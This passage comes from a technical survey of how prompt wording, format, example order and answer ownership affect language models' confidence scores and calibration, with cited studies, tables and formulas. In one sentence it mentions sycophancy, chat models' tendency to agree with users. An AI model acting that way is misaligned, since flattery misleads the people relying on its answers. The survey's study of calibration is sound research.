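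Shuffling the examples tends to cancel out recency bias, because each label sometimes comes last. But reordering doesn't change how often each label appears, so the bias towards frequent labels remains and needs a separate correction, such as contextual calibration.

The main drawback is the extra computation, since every order needs its own query. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, so users have to sample a few, and Jayasekera and colleagues base the number on the available computing power. On the mathematics problems, each doubling of the number of orders helped about half as much as the one before. Log loss fell by 0.026 from one order to two, by 0.014 from two to four, and by 0.007 from four to eight. Long lists of examples also increase the computation per query. If 240 examples take up 100 tokens each, the model has to read 24,000 tokens of examples per order, or 384,000 tokens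 to answer one question with 16 orders.

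## Rewording and reformatting the same question

Like the order of interchangeable examples, a prompt's wording and layout are arbitrary features, and every user changes them. Most of the evidence about their effects comes from open models and from commercial models released by April 2025.

### When two prompts ask the same question

A consistent reasoner gives the same probabilities after two prompts only if they ask for the same thing. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on measuring chatbots' recommendations, argues that whether two prompts ask for the same thing depends on the task and the rule for judging answers, not just on how similar their wording is. Adding "available in France" to a request barely changes the text, but it can rightly change the recommendation.

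Cox and colleagues paraphrase "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Both questions have one answer, Henry Campbell-Bannerman. "Name a British Prime Minister who served after Arthur Balfour" has more than twenty correct answers despite its similar wording, so a model should be less certain of its answer.

Researchers guard against such shifts in different ways. Xia and colleagues reword only the instruction before the question. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, mostly change letter case and separators. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, had GPT-5.4 replace one to three words with equivalents and rejected rewrites with the wrong number of changes, which checks length rather than meaning. Cautious edits are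 less likely to cause these shifts, but they cover less of the variety in what people type.

Cox and colleagues reworded whole questions. The published code for their study, xocelyk's *paraphrase-uncertainty*, supplies six paraphrases for each question, but its instructions don't mention checking that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Some of the sensitivity they measured may therefore be a correct response to a change in meaning.

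Larger edits to a prompt change the task, so they are not rewordings. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo et al., 2025) found that calibration depends on prompt style, but the styles it compared require different outputs, such as worked reasoning or a stated probability.

A study also needs to measure how much results vary between identical runs. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that review scientific papers, measured this by re-running its original prompts on the same 30 papers. Only differences larger than this variation count as effects of wording.

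### Several wordings instead of one

Cox and colleagues tested whether a model's errors are easier to predict if the samples come from several wordings. They used the first 1,000 validation questions from each of two sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real search queries). The procedure has four steps:

1. A GPT model writes paraphrases of the question.
2. The model under test answers each of K wordings n times, which gives K × n answers.
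3. Software turns each answer into a point, with answers of similar meaning close together, and computes how widely the points spread.
4. This spread serves as the uncertainty score. A higher score should mean that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

To place the points, the software measures how strongly each answer entails the others and derives coordinates from the resulting network of links.

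Write eₖⱼ for the point of the j-th answer to wording k, ēₖ for the average point for that wording and ē for the average of all points. The total variance splits into two parts:

mean ‖eₖⱼ − ē‖² = mean ‖eₖⱼ − ēₖ‖² + mean ‖ēₖ − ē‖².

The vertical bars denote distance. The first term on the right is the within-prompt part, and the second is the between-prompt part. This is the earlier variance formula with points in place of ones and zeros.

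The table gives the AUROC of the total variance for GPT-3.5, averaged over five runs.

| Wordings × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

With twelve answers, using four wordings instead of one raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.835 to 0.874. Six answers to six wordings did slightly better than twelve answers to one wording. The best number of wordings is less certain because the TriviaQA results varied by about 0.01 between runs.

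The benefit also depends on the uncertainty score. On Natural Questions, the AUROC of plain entropy stayed at about 0.54 no matter how many wordings the researchers used.

Cox and colleagues call these gains better calibration, but AUROC measures only how well the score ranks the answers.

The researchers also tried adding irrelevant tokens and varying the system message. Paraphrasing helped most and didn't reduce accuracy. Varying the temperature also improved AUROC, but accuracy fell.

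They justify pooling the answers with ergodic theory, the mathematics of long-run averages. They represent the wordings as equal arcs of a circle and move around it in steps of an irrational length, which in the long run visits every arc equally often. Making the arcs equal assumes that every wording is equally likely. The theorem doesn't justify that assumption, and picking wordings at random would lead to the same average.

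### The prompt sensitivity ratio

The table compares twelve answers to one wording of a question with two answers to each of six wordings. In Llama 2 7B, paraphrasing helped the chat version much more than the base version.

| Model and questions | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
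| Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

To measure how much of the uncertainty comes from wording, Cox and colleagues divide the between-prompt variance by the total:

ρ = (between + ε) / (total + 2ε),

where ε is 0.0001 and prevents division by zero. A model that ignores wording doesn't score zero, because the average points for two small samples differ by chance. Cox and colleagues therefore compare ρ with a baseline of 1/n, where n is the number of answers per wording.

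This baseline is accurate only for many wordings. If wording has no effect, the assignment of answers to wordings is arbitrary. K × n points can differ from their overall average in K × n − 1 independent ways, and K − 1 of these are differences between wordings. Leaving ε aside, the expected ratio is therefore

(K − 1) / (K × n − 1),

which approaches 1/n as K grows. The table compares both baselines with the Llama 2 results on TriviaQA.

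| Wordings × answers | 1/n | Exact baseline | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 16.7% | 9.1% | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 25.0% | 18.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| 4 × 3 | 33.3% | 27.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% |
| 6 × 2 | 50.0% | 45.5% | 52.8% | 53.5% |

The corrected baseline makes both models look more sensitive to wording, but ε causes the formula to overstate that sensitivity. If all twelve answers to a question mean the same thing, both variances are zero and ρ is ε/(2ε), or 50%, which is a high sensitivity score for a perfectly consistent model.

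This could explain a lot of the results for two wordings. A model that ignored wording but gave twelve matching answers to 61% of the questions would average 0.61 × 50% + 0.39 × 9.1%, or 34%. If it gave twelve matching answers to 71% of the questions, it would average 38%. The chat model's higher ratio might therefore be partly due to its more uniform answers.

With six wordings, matching answers can't raise the average above 50%. Both models scored higher than that, as they did on Natural Questions (53.4% for the base model and 54.6% for the chat model), so some of the sensitivity is real. The models differ by only about one percentage point at six wordings.

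### Does sensitivity mean overfitting?

Cox and colleagues infer that the chat model has overfitted, meaning it learned to respond to particular token strings instead of to the question's meaning. They suggest that post-training caused this.

The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly. An overfitted model does better on its training examples than on new ones, so a direct test would compare wordings that were common in the training data with equivalent wordings that were rare or absent. Cox and colleagues compared paraphrases without knowing which ones the model had seen.

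Narrower answer distributions could produce the same results. If post-training makes a model repeat one answer to any given wording, twelve samples from that wording will be nearly identical, and only a new wording can produce a different answer. The ratio of between-wording variance to total variance can then rise even if the between-wording variance itself falls. Suppose a base model has a total variance of 0.20, of which 0.04 is between wordings, and its chat version has a total of 0.06, of which 0.03 is between wordings. The ratio rises from 20% to 50%, although the chat version is less sensitive to wording in absolute terms.

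Qin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about post-training. In their study of 50 open models, including several from the Qwen3 family, almost all the instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to prompt format than their base versions. They measured sensitivity by how combinations of words affect the model's score for the right answer.

For two words A and B, the combined effect is

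I = v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither),

where v is the log-odds of the right answer, log[p/(1 − p)], when the researchers hide the other words. Take the question "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?" and some invented scores. With "NOT" and "eggs" both hidden, v is 0. It is 0.1 with only "NOT" visible, −0.5 with only "eggs" and 1.2 with both. The combined effect is 1.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 + 0, or 1.6. In other words, the pair adds 1.6 to what the words contribute separately.

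Qin and colleagues compute such effects for every combination of words, under several prompt formats. For each effect large enough to matter, they divide the change between two formats by the effect's average size. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the effect reverses direction. Model averages range from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3.

These values are high on a scale that ends at 2, but the outputs were steadier than the values suggest. Even when a model gave the same answer under both formats, 60% to 80% of the important effects had reversed, more than doubled or fallen by more than half. Many of those changes must have cancelled each other out or been too small to alter the answer.

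The findings of Cox and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues can both be true, since one study measures a share of the variance in sampled answers and the other measures changes in how words combine. Together, the findings give little support to the general claim that post-training makes models overfit to wording.

### What makes a model less sensitive

Qin and colleagues also found that larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same family. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network. This difference remained when the researchers compared models with similar numbers of active parameters. They suggest that a small change of format may send the same question through different parts of a mixture-of-experts network.

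Adding solved examples to the prompt, which can clarify the task and the format, also reduced sensitivity. The first example usually accounted for most of the reduction. The conclusions about all four factors were the same with paraphrased and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks.

All four factors mainly stabilised the effects of small groups of words. Effects that depend on many words at once started out the least stable and hardly improved.

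Liu and Chu looked for a cause inside the network, in eleven models with at most 4 billion parameters. They treat the log-probability of the right answer as a smooth function of the model's internal state h. For two prompts with nearby states, the difference is approximately bounded:

|difference in log p| ≤ ‖gradient of log p‖ × ‖difference in h‖.

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in h affects log p. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the states for equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Liu and Chu also trained an image classifier for comparison, which tended to bring pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because the models fail to bring equivalent prompts together.

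A large upper bound allows a large difference in probability but doesn't cause one. In a more direct test, Liu and Chu forced the internal states for two prompts to match at one layer, which reduced sensitivity. This shows that the distance between the states affects sensitivity, but not why training leaves equivalent prompts so far apart.

They also found that, in nine of the eleven models, differences among 12 prompt templates explained far more of the variation in the raw score for the next token than differences among 500 questions did.

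A template can change the raw scores a lot without much effect on which option the model prefers or how sure it is, because the probabilities depend only on the gaps between those scores. For example, a template that ends with "Answer:" may raise the raw scores of A, B, C and D together, because any letter is now a likely next token.

### Spacing, case and answer options

Surface errors can change a model's internal state more than paraphrases do. Liu and Chu edited one to three words, or made one to three changes to spacing, letter case or punctuation. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the internal state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, case and punctuation, and then replacement words. This is probably because a misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar tokens, while a synonym leaves the other tokens unchanged. The distances between internal states show that confidence could change,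 but not by how much.

Part of the reported sensitivity to format comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. When they scored Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge by the probabilities of the answer options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model judged the written replies instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

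People checked 600 replies for each benchmark and largely agreed with the language model's judgements. For 73% of the questions, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on whether the reply was correct. On GPQA, it was only 52%, so the scoring method can't explain all of the sensitivity.

A template that elicits a full sentence can lower the raw option probabilities without changing the answer, which is a problem for anyone who uses them as a measure of confidence. Accuracy can hide changes in confidence, because a model that gives the right option 95% probability under one format and 55% under another is correct both times. *POSIX* (2024), a sensitivity index, addresses this by including how much the log-likelihood of the same response varies across prompts.

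The order of answer options should be tested separately. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) reverses the options and checks whether the model still chooses the same content. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), earlier studies found that answer order and labels can strongly affect models' replies to survey questions. If a model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 70% as option A and 40% as option D, averaging the two gives 55% and reduces the effect of any preference for a particular letter.

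### Ten confidence scores under ten instructions

A confidence score can change with wording even when the answer stays the same. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of computing confidence on 11 models with 7 to 123 billion parameters, including GPT-4o, whose size is unknown. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The researchers define three properties:

- **Robustness:** confidence stays the same when the instruction changes but the answer doesn't.
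- **Stability:** with one fixed prompt, differently worded answers with the same meaning get the same confidence.
- **Sensitivity:** with one fixed prompt, answers with different meanings get different confidence.

To measure robustness, they gave each model ten instructions, such as "Answer the question with minimal words" and "Provide an answer for the question without explanation". The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling couldn't cause differences. For each question, the researchers kept the instructions whose answers matched the answer to the default instruction, then computed

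robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence.

The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so the lowest possible robustness is 0.5, not 0. A robustness of 0.95 means a typical spread of 5 percentage points.

Stability applies the same formula to the largest group of matching answers among ten samples at temperature 0.7. Sensitivity compares the largest group with the smallest. It is the absolute difference between the average confidence gap between members of different groups and the average gap between members of the largest group.

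In the earlier Canberra example, suppose the six samples that name Canberra each get a confidence of 0.9 and the single "Melbourne" gets 0.6. Stability for this question is then 1, because all the Canberra answers have the same score, and sensitivity is 0.3. The table gives the range of the averages on the four datasets.

| Confidence score | Computed from | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
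|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Token probabilities, adjusted for length | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, rescaled | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Boosted probability | Token probabilities, adjusted for several likely tokens | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.01–0.07 |
| P(True) | The model's judgement of its answer | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
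| Stated confidence | A number the model gives | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| SAPLMA | Internal state at the answer's last token | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
| P(IK) | Internal state at the question's last token | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention score | Attention patterns | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Hidden score | Internal states | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.04 |
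| Calib1 | A separate model that reads question and answer | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.06–0.07 |

Most of the scores barely changed when the instructions were reworded, but they also barely changed when the answer's meaning did. The five scores available for GPT-4o showed much the same pattern. Its stated confidence, for example, had a robustness of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.11.

High averages can hide severe failures on individual questions. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers under all ten instructions, but its stated confidence was 100% five times and 0% five times, the least robust result possible.

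### Why a useless score can look robust

A constant confidence score has perfect robustness and stability but no sensitivity, and it doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. P(IK) is nearly constant for any single question. It is a small classifier trained to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly, so it gives the same confidence to every answer sampled from one prompt. It can still identify difficult questions, and it had the best average ranking across the study's measures.

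Compressing a score can raise its robustness without making it better at identifying errors. For example, Platt scaling, which puts sequence likelihood through a fitted curve, raised robustness from about 0.95 to 0.99, but the average AUROC did not change on any dataset. Across the study, robustness had a negative rank correlation with AUROC (−0.33) and with sensitivity (−0.47).

The robustness figures also leave out cases in which a new instruction changed the answer, so those changes don't count as failures. On average, Xia and colleagues kept 64% of the instructions on PopQA, 70% on Natural Questions, 86% on SciQ and 88% on TriviaQA. These shares include the default instruction, which was always kept. Among the other nine, about 40% changed the answer on PopQA and 14% on TriviaQA. Rewording an instruction to answer briefly therefore changed many answers on the harder questions.

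Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate, because two different wrong answers may both deserve a confidence of 10%. The researchers therefore compared cases where both answers were right or both wrong with cases where only one was right. The sensitivity of P(True) rose from 0.23 to 0.35 when only one answer was right. For stated confidence, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.09, so the models gave nearly the same figure for a right answer as for a wrong one.

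The researchers left out scores that compare repeated samples. Semantic entropy, for example, would have zero sensitivity by design. To distinguish between answers, a user would need to add the share of samples that support each one.

### Rewording the request for confidence

Stated confidence looks robust in the table partly because the test hardly changed the prompt that produces it. The model first answers the question and then receives a separate request for its confidence. If a reworded instruction leads to the same answer, that request is almost identical to the one that follows the original instruction.

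Xia and colleagues also reworded that request. Seven versions asked for a probability from 0 to 1, a percentage, a score out of 10, a "confidence" or "certainty" figure, or a phrase such as "Likely". The model either wrote out the phrase or picked it from lettered options. They converted every reply to a number between 0 and 1. Average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, so the typical spread grew from 1.4 to 8.7 percentage points.

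Some of that spread comes from converting phrases to numbers. The strongest phrase, "Almost certain", counts as 0.95, so a model that gives 100% in one format and this phrase in another appears less confident in the second. Changing the numerical scale or swapping "confidence" for "certainty" had less effect than asking for phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble, particularly with lettered phrases.

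### Averaging over paraphrases

Averaging over several paraphrases makes the answer distribution depend less on any one wording. Cox and colleagues' results suggest that this often works better than drawing the same number of samples from one prompt.

Averaging over wordings still takes more work and computation than the number of samples suggests. A person or a model has to write the paraphrases. The model being tested must also process each wording as a separate prompt, which takes little computation for a short question but much more for one that comes with a long document. As with shuffled examples, a threshold set before averaging may no longer be suitable afterward.

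A paraphrase that changes the meaning causes a more serious problem. Suppose the model gives Campbell-Bannerman a probability of 0.9 on each of three good versions of the Balfour question. A fourth version asks for any Prime Minister who served after Balfour, and the model gives Campbell-Bannerman 0.1. The average falls to 0.7 and the between-prompt uncertainty rises, even though the model answered every version sensibly.

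Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show how the choice of average affects this problem. Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one answer and a confidence score. It works as follows:

1. Give each possible answer a score of 1 minus its confidence, so that unlikely answers score high.
2. On questions with known answers, find the threshold that about 90% of the right answers score at or below.
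3. For a new question, keep every option that scores at or below the threshold.

If the new questions resemble the earlier ones, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. Xin and colleagues combine the scores from several paraphrases before setting the threshold. For the four versions of the Balfour question, Campbell-Bannerman scores 0.1 three times and 0.9 once. The mean is 0.3, but using the worst case gives 0.9, so a single bad paraphrase determines the result. Xin and colleagues also tried a weighted mean that gives less weight to paraphrases whose internal representations are further from the original's.

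On seven multiple-choice benchmarks, the method produced sets up to two to four times smaller than methods based on raw probabilities. Most of the reduction came from a small classifier trained on the model's internal states. The paraphrases mainly made the results more consistent when questions were reworded.

If users reword the new questions but the earlier ones keep their original wording, the 90% guarantee also requires that paraphrases of a reworded question have the same distribution as paraphrases of the original. A paraphraser that drops a detail breaks this condition, because a later paraphrase cannot restore the detail.

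Researchers have to check paraphrases by comparing the questions themselves. For example, they can ask people or a separate model whether each paraphrase has exactly the same correct answers as the original. Discarding paraphrases that lead to unusual answers would remove bad paraphrases, but also the real disagreements that the method is meant to find.

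## How confidence is asked for and whose answer it is

Prompts for measuring confidence can differ in more than how they word the question. One may ask only for an answer, while another also asks for a probability. A prompt may also present an answer as the model's own or as the user's. These differences can change the confidence score a lot even when the answer stays the same.

### The same answer after different prompts

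Researchers disagree about whether token confidence or stated confidence is better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the result can depend on the prompt after which researchers read the token probabilities. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask a model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. This gives an answer and a stated confidence.
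2. Mark the answer right or wrong with an automatic rule.
3. Place the same answer after different prompts and compute its length-normalised token confidence each time, without letting the model generate anything new.

The experiment used five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, and four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. The table gives the averages. The bare prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:".

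| | After the bare question | After the prompt that produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token confidence | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of token confidence | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE of token confidence | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 |

The prompt changes whether token confidence is too low or too high, although the average ECE looks unaffected. Token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the prompt that produced the answer. Which prompt gives the lower ECE therefore depends largely on how often the model is right. The prompt that produced the answer usually gave the lower ECE in the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, but never did in the other ten.

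AUROC rose in every setting, so the prompt must have changed how the answers ranked against each other.

A researcher would usually conclude that stated confidence ranks answers better than token confidence if token confidence was read after the bare question, and the opposite if it was read after the other prompt. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings by ECE and in 8 by AUROC, counting only cases where the 95% intervals showed a clear winner under both prompts. The difference in ECE between the two signals averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and changing the prompt shifted it by 0.287.

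The shifts were at least as big in four larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The effect was smaller in base models, and the AUROC of token confidence rose in only 9 of 20 settings, although many of the base models' replies were dropped because they did not follow the requested format. Kim and Kang did not test any closed models.

### Which part of the prompt matters

The two prompts in the table differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the parts of the longer prompt one at a time and put either "Answer:" or "Guess:" directly before the answer. Each cell below gives mean token confidence, then AUROC.

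| The user's message | With "Answer:" | With "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.185, 0.549 | 0.229, 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562, 0.722 | 0.582, 0.719 |
| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.608, 0.742 | 0.663, 0.759 |
| Full prompt | 0.612, 0.709 | 0.732, 0.757 |

Most of the change comes from telling the model to reply with a short guess. A chat model given only a question often begins with a full sentence, so a name on its own can be an improbable reply even if the model would certainly have named that person. This would explain the low scores, and the multiple-choice results are consistent with it. In the multiple-choice version, the simplest prompt already asked for only one letter, and the ECE comparison moved by only 0.027 on average in four of the five models. Qwen3.5-9B was the exception, with shifts of 0.343 and 0.148 on the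 two datasets.

When "Guess:" came before the answer, asking for a probability raised mean token confidence from 0.663 to 0.732 but left the ranking almost unchanged. The answers were the same, so confidence rose without any gain in accuracy. The effect of each edit depends on the edits made before it, so these figures are not exact shares of the total effect.

An answer also tends to have high token confidence under the prompt that produced it, because greedy decoding chose its tokens for their high probability under that prompt. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers by asking only for a short guess. The original answers had token confidence 0.187 higher than the second set when scored after the full prompt, but the two sets differed by 0.008 when scored after the bare question.

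Xia and colleagues found that the likelihood of an answer typically varied by only 5 or 6 percentage points when they reworded the instruction, which seems to conflict with these results, but their instructions already asked for a short reply. Kim and Kang's three prompts that ask for a short guess also give similar averages, from 0.562 to 0.612 with "Answer:". Moving from the short-guess instruction to the full prompt never clearly changed which signal was better. Xia and colleagues also measured each answer's likelihood under the instruction that had produced it, whereas Kim and Kang used the bare question to score answers it had not produced. Token confidence can therefore change little with small rewordings but greatly when the prompt no longer asks for a short answer.

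Kim and Kang recommend measuring token confidence with the prompt the system will use, and basing any threshold on those measurements. A threshold of 0.5 would reject most answers after the bare question but accept most of the same answers after the full prompt.

### Rating a supplied answer

Stated confidence has its own problems, which show up when the researcher chooses the answer. Kim and Kang put an answer after "Guess:" without telling the model where the answer came from, and let the model write only the probability.

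Models' confidence in a correct answer depended on the form in which it was written. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and models gave the main form 11 percentage points more confidence on average than the first alternative listed. The main form also matched the models' own correct answers more often, 77% of the time compared with 18% for the alternative.

Correctness mattered less. A right answer got only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. In 46% of such pairs, both answers got the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer got more. The models could at least recognise irrelevant answers, giving those taken from unrelated questions an average confidence of 18%.

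On questions that a model had answered wrong, it gave its own answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the right answer. The gap could come from a bias toward its own words, but a model that has learned a falsehood should also rate it highly, whoever wrote it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of network components that respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is right, which supports the idea that stated confidence depends more on having an answer than on its truth.

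### A checklist for comparisons

Kim and Kang use their findings to list what papers should report when comparing token confidence with stated confidence. The second column gives the evidence for each item.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | Answers score higher in the prompt that produced them |
| Whether token confidence and the correctness label both refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead lowered mean token confidence by 0.458 in the full prompt |
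| The full prompt and chat template for reading token confidence, and where the answer starts | Changing the prompt moved the ECE comparison by 0.287 |
| How token probabilities are combined | Using only the first token moved it by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| The rule for marking answers correct, and the answer format | Requiring an exact match moved it by 0.181 after the bare question but 0.005 after the full prompt |
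| A ranking measure as well as ECE | ECE depends on accuracy, so the two can favour different signals |
| How ECE is computed | Other estimators moved the comparison by at most 0.027 on average |
| Intervals for the difference between the signals | Some apparent winners are within the noise |
| The source and exact text of any supplied answer | Spelling alone moved stated confidence by 11 points |

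The prompt affects uncertainty estimates more than the choice of estimator does, though papers on calibration often discuss the estimator at more length. The experiments cover short answers in English, so the effects may differ in size for long replies or conversations.

### Instruction tuning and the chat template

Researchers usually test a base model on plain text and its instruction-tuned version inside a chat template, so a difference in calibration could come from the instruction tuning or from the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by also running their six tuned models without the template.

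On MMLU, the probabilities of the four answer letters served as the confidence in each option. Tuning was the main cause of the rise in ECE, increasing it on its own by an average of 13.1 percentage points, from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the template raised ECE by another 2.7 points, ranging from 0.2 points in Qwen3-4B to 4.9 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The 2.7 points estimated for the template may not all come from its control tokens, because the instruction also changed. The prompt without a template introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the one with a template told the model to answer the question. Kim and Kang's results suggest that changing the instruction can affect token probabilities by itself.

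### Whose answer it is

A chat template also marks who wrote each piece of text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn, either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked for confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a choice from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high".

All six models were more confident in an answer shown as their own, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. With phrases, Qwen3-30B's confidence rose by 46 points, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose by only 2.5. The table gives average ECE, with the user's version in the last column.

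| Method | Base model | Tuned, no template | Tuned, own answer | Tuned, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The researchers call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user, should have had the opposite effect and made the user's answers look better.

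That inference is somewhat reasonable. In ordinary use, the answer in the assistant's turn is the one the model chose, and such answers are right more often than a random option. In this test, the researchers placed each of the four options there, so the hint was misleading three times out of four when the model knew the answer. But the model still had the question and the options and could have judged the answer on its merits, so a hint about who wrote it should have added little.

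The two versions also differ in more than who wrote the answer. When the answer was the model's own, the model was asked how confident it was that "your answer" was correct. In the other version, it was asked about "the answer", in a single message that introduced the question differently. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each difference.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

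Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a simple remedy. After the model answers as usual, they start a new prompt, put the question and the answer in the user's message, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. This needs no training or access to token probabilities.

ECE fell on average with all three methods. It fell below the base models' level with phrases and close to it with percentages, but remained about twice as high with P(True). The effect also appeared on school mathematics, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and MMLU questions without listed options, where ECE improved by an average of 6 to 18 points depending on the task and method. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 was likewise 8 to 22 points more confident in answers presented as its own.

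The large gains on the original MMLU test partly reflect its design. The model had to rate all four options, only one of which was right, so its confidences for each question should have added up to 100%, an average of 25% per option. But they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were shown as the model's own, depending on the method, and to between 135% and 243% when they were shown as the user's. Almost any change that lowers confidence will therefore improve ECE, and a model that gave 25% confidence every time would have an ECE of zero.

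Such a model would have a Brier score of 0.1875. With the remedy, the six models averaged 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases, so only phrases did better than this constant, and only slightly. Both Qwen3 models did much better than average with phrases, scoring about 0.06. The paper does not report AUROC, so it's unclear how much the remedy helps a user find the wrong answers.

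The remedy could also do harm when a model is underconfident, because it mostly lowers confidence. A team using it would need to check a sample of its own questions first and reset its threshold afterwards.

### Asking without an answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked models for their confidence without including an answer in the prompt. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o ten science questions at a time and asked each model how many it could answer correctly. They asked for the answers in a separate prompt.

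The fairest comparison is with a prompt that asks the model to answer the ten questions and then estimate its score, since both versions cover ten questions. Asking for the estimate without the answers lowered the average ECE across nine groups of questions, from high school to doctoral level. It fell from 0.25 to 0.14 in Llama 3 70B, from 0.39 to 0.14 in Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.18 to 0.13 in GPT-4o. The benefit was largest on hard questions. But on college biology, where Llama 3 70B was right 90% of the time, its ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

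Writing down an answer thus seems to raise a model's confidence in it, as the ownership results suggest. The drawback of an estimate such as "six out of ten" is that the user can't tell which six answers are correct.

### Numbers, scales and phrases

Most requests for stated confidence use a scale from 0 to 100, but models use few of its values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on about 3,000 questions. Three numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of reports, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did.

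When almost every answer gets one of three numbers, most of the bins used for ECE are empty and small changes in the bins can change the result. Dai and Wang therefore rely on a measure from psychology called meta-d′. In the simplified form they use,

meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of right answers with high confidence, F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, and z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If confidence says nothing about correctness, H equals F and the result is zero.

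A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best result in all six models and in Llama 3 8B, a seventh model added as a check. The scale from 0 to 5 gave the worst. The differences are real but small. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 1.92 on the 0 to 20 scale and 1.84 on the 0 to 100 scale. If it gave high confidence to half its wrong answers, those scores would mean it gave high confidence to 97.3% and 96.7% of its right answers, respectively.

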